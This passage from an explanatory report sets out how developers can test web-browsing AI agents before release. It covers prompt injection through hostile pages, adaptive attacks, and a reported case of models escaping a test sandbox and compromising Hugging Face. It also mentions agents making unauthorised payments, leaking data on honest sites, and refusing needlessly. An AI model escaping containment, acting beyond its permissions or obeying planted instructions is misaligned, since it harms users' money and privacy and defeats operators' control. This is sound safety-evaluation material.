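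The three agencies advise organisations to attack their own controls before deploying them, using both people and AI systems, and to work with independent evaluators. They also recommend giving agents only the access they need and limiting network connections, ideally to an approved list. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where companies test models. Isolation matters because tests can cause real damage. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

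The agencies' guidance only partly fits GUI agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. An agent that paid for a hotel room without permission could qualify. But the agencies treat actions caused by a planted instruction as instructed, so a company that counted only control incidents could miss the attacks that SIR measures.

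Other NIST work covers different parts of the test plan:

- In CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre introduced a January 2026 draft on how to choose, run and report benchmarks for models and agents. It would help with the repeatable parts of the plan, such as ordinary tasks.
- *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) is a draft classification of attacks and defences, open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agents. Developers could use it to check whether their manipulated screens leave out a known type of attack.
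- The control overlays will adapt NIST's general security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026, both of these were still proposals.

NAAIMES (2026), an international evaluation network, warns that testing agents raises extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and the set-up of the test environment. Its guidance does not cover adversarial testing, so evaluators who follow it still need a separate plan for testing agents against hostile screens.

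OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, drawing on more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The document lists risks but doesn't give a test procedure, and OWASP describes it as a starting point for reducing the risks of agents that plan and act. OWASP has also released version 0.8 of a system for scoring those risks, which could help a developer decide which failures to fix first. A developer who uses the list should still add the tempting-disclosure tests, because an agent can overshare on a legitimate website without a security breach.

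### Results that should delay a release

Most of this guidance is voluntary, and several of the NIST documents are still drafts. The company therefore has to decide which results are unacceptable, and it should do so before testing so that the results can't influence the decision. The limits should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises public pages can be allowed more mistakes than one with access to an inbox and a saved payment card.

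Five kinds of result are good reasons for delay:

- A repeatable failure that causes serious or irreversible harm, such as a payment without approval or the disclosure of a password. One case is enough, since the developer now knows how it happens and an attacker may find out.
- Frequent success by an adaptive attacker against an agent with access to private accounts or files. Opus 4.8's 24% within ten attempts would be too high for such an agent to work unsupervised, even though the fixed attack succeeded only 4% of the time.
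- Regular leaks on honest websites. Users can't protect themselves by avoiding suspicious pages, and existing guardrails rarely catch this kind of disclosure.
- A clear decline from the previous version in refusals, stopping or discretion, even if the agent now completes more tasks.
- So many needless refusals or questions that users are likely to approve everything or switch the safeguards off.

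Too little evidence is also a reason to delay release. Suppose a company expects a regular user to meet 100 independent attacks a year and wants that user's annual risk to stay below 5%. Each attack must have less than about a 0.05% chance of succeeding. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 5,800 independent tests without a failure. At $5 per run, an estimate for Opus 4.8 based on Xiong and colleagues' figures, the tests would cost about $29,000. A large company could easily afford that, but it would find it much harder to create 5,800 hostile pages that differ in meaningful ways.

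A company that can't produce that evidence could release a more limited product. For example, the agent could search for rooms but leave logging in and paying to the user. Successful attacks would then do less harm, so the company could accept a higher attack success rate.

After fixing a failure, the developer should test the agent on new examples as well as the original one, because the fix may work only for that page. The developer should also repeat the whole test plan after release. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that models, tools and interfaces continue to change once an agent is in use, and that safeguards which worked at launch may stop working. For example, an agent that used to stop at the payment step might miss it after a model update or on a new checkout page.
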